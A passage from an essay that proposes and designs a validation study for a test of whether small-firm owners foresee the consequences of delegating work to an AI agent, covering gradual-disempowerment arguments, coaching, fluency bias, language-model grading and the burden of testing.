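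Kulveit and colleagues doubt that redistributing the income would solve the problem, because it would make citizens depend on the state just when the state needed them less. Even if Davidson is right about who would end up with the power, consent is still a problem, because most of the people who delegated would not have chosen that outcome either.

Davidson also argues that a slow process gives people time to respond as problems appear. This is a good reply as long as they keep the means to respond. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes temporary delegation or dependence from permanent disempowerment, which also requires that people have no realistic way of regaining their influence. The owner who lets Jonas go faces the same problem on a smaller scale.

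Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out conflict and organised resistance, which have often changed how societies used a technology. Resistance may well come, but it would have to come from voters, unions and regulators, because one owner's refusal to sign would have little effect.

The test can still cover the part of the combined effect that would reach her own firm. The interviewer could ask, "Suppose most wholesalers let their buyers go this year. Would you still need only three months to replace Jonas?" A good answer would be that hiring would probably take longer and cost more, because many firms would be looking for the same few people. She can act on that, for instance by keeping Jonas longer.

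### How to find out whether the test works

A validation study could recruit 450 small-firm owners who have already decided to use an AI agent and randomly assign them to three groups of 150. A fourth group would be people who have supervised an agent in a similar firm for at least a year.

| Group | What they do at the start | What the comparison could show |
|---|---|---|
| 150 owners | Take the test | Whether high scorers foresee more |
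| 150 owners | Learn the answers to an old version, then take a new one | Whether coaching raises scores without improving foresight |
| 150 owners | Take no test | Whether the test itself changes what owners do |
| 30 experienced supervisors | Take the test about a fictional firm, without the trial day | Whether people who should do well do so |

The owners taking the test would also rate their own understanding, answer a true-or-false quiz about the terms and take a short vocabulary test. They should write down what they expect after six and twelve months, including the spending limit, the number of contracts nobody has reviewed, and the time and cost of taking the work back.

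At six and twelve months, researchers who don't know the test scores would compare these predictions with the firms' records. They would ask every owner whether the agent had done anything surprising and, if so, what that had cost. Each owner would also run the firm without the agent for another day, to show whether taking the work back had become harder.

Counting only the surprises that owners report would be misleading, because an owner who checks her contracts will find bad ones that a careless owner misses. An outside accountant should therefore review a random sample of contracts from every firm.

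It would be wrong to let an owner start if she doesn't know how to stop the agent, so the researchers would have to correct that mistake before she starts. Her first score might then predict nothing, because she no longer has the false belief. The researchers could find out what uncorrected mistakes lead to by having other volunteers run a simulated firm through a year of decisions in an hour or two, with no real money at stake.

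Before collecting any data, the researchers should publish the results that would count against the test:

- Two trained scorers often disagree, with a kappa below 0.6 on either part that has a pass mark.
- The experienced supervisors score no better than the owners.
- Owners with high scores predict the next year no better than owners with low scores.
- The true-or-false quiz predicts surprises just as well. It would then be the better choice, because it takes far less time.
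- Coached owners get higher scores but do no better on the days without the agent.

A small study could fail to show that a useful test works, or make a useless one look useful. If the correlation between scores and accurate predictions were 0.30 among 150 owners, the true value could plausibly lie between about 0.15 and 0.44. With 30 owners, the plausible range would be about −0.07 to 0.60, so the researchers could not tell whether high scorers predicted more accurately.

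### Coaching and fluency

If suppliers want customers to pass, some will teach them the answers. Corrected feedback has the same weakness when researchers repeat their questions, and the biobank quiz avoided it by using a new question for each retest. The owner's test could do the same by changing both the numbers and the story. A new growth question might use a rise of 12% a month and ask when the limit will exceed the firm's cash reserves. An owner could answer this by counting doublings but not by repeating a memorised "20 months". Suppliers should do more coaching that helps customers with new questions, because it teaches them how to work out the answer.

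Open questions can also favour people who talk well. In a presentation, Sugarman (2013) listed literacy, the research setting and the approach to obtaining consent among the things that seem to affect comprehension. In *study suggests clarity in informed consent*, Jane Otado, a research participant advocate, reports that most participants did not answer an open-ended question about what they had understood, and suggests that some may have thought there were no risks to mention. A blank answer could therefore reflect confusion, shyness or a reasonable belief that there was nothing to say, so the interviewer should follow it up before scoring it.

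Owners could also answer by drawing how the limit grows or by sorting cards that describe what the agent may do. The day without the agent depends least on fluency, because owners have to do the work rather than describe it. If owners' vocabulary predicts their interview scores much better than it predicts how well they manage on that day, the interview is probably measuring fluency as well as foresight.

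### Grading by language model

The validation study would produce about 6,600 answers. If two people each spent a minute on every answer, grading would take 220 hours. A language model could grade the answers far faster, but overall agreement with human graders would be weak evidence that it grades well.

If 90 of 100 answers are good and 10 are poor, a model that passes all of them agrees with the human graders 90% of the time, yet its kappa is 0, because chance alone would produce the same agreement. The model would also miss every owner who needs help. Researchers should therefore report the share of poor answers the model identifies, separately for each question.

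Some parts will probably be easier for the model to grade than others. "Twenty months" is easy to check, but the grader has to know the firm to judge an answer about the dairy contract. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with easily verifiable results and on open-ended ones. They were writing about AI's abilities in general, but the same gap could make a model less reliable at grading the questions that most need an open answer.

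A model might also give higher marks to longer or more polished answers. To check, researchers could write the same answer in plain and in polished language and see whether the mark changes. They should also keep a fixed set of answers graded by people and rerun the model on it after every update.

If the owner takes the test online, she could have her agent write the answers, and the score would then measure what the agent knows about the terms. An interview avoids this, and a model can still grade the transcript. People should grade every answer that counts towards a pass mark, as well as a random tenth of the rest. The supplier's model should not be the only grader, for the same reason that the supplier's staff should not control the panel.

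### The burden of testing

Molyneux, Gikonyo and colleagues (2007), in *Incorporating a quiz into informed consent processes*, point out that researchers rarely consider how people feel about being tested. Evidence from one large trial is fairly reassuring. Sugarman, Corneli and colleagues (2011), in *Are there adverse consequences of quizzing during informed consent for HIV research?*, surveyed 525 people in China and Thailand who injected drugs and had taken a quiz when they joined an HIV prevention trial. Of these, 97% thought a quiz was a good way to check understanding. Only 6% had felt pressured, 5% anxious and 5% bored, while 13% had not found the questions easy.

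People with more schooling were less likely to say they didn't mind the quiz, so researchers shouldn't assume that it bothers mainly the least educated. Some participants may have said they didn't mind out of politeness, since they were joining the trial that used the quiz. Sugarman and colleagues conclude that quizzing can be a problem for a minority and call for research on other ways to ensure comprehension.

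The owner's test would be much more demanding than that quiz, because it includes a long interview and a day of unusually hard work. Repeated testing adds to the strain. One expert whom Beskow and Weinfurt interviewed worried that it makes participants feel "put on the spot", with no guarantee that they will understand more afterwards.

Whether the extra burden is worthwhile depends on what the owner stands to lose. Suppose the day without the agent costs the firm 500 euros in lost work, and a way to reverse the delegation is worth 10,000 euros to an owner. The day then pays for itself if it persuades at least one owner in 20 to keep that option. For an agent that only drafts replies to customers, the day would hardly ever pay for itself, and two or three questions about scope would be enough.
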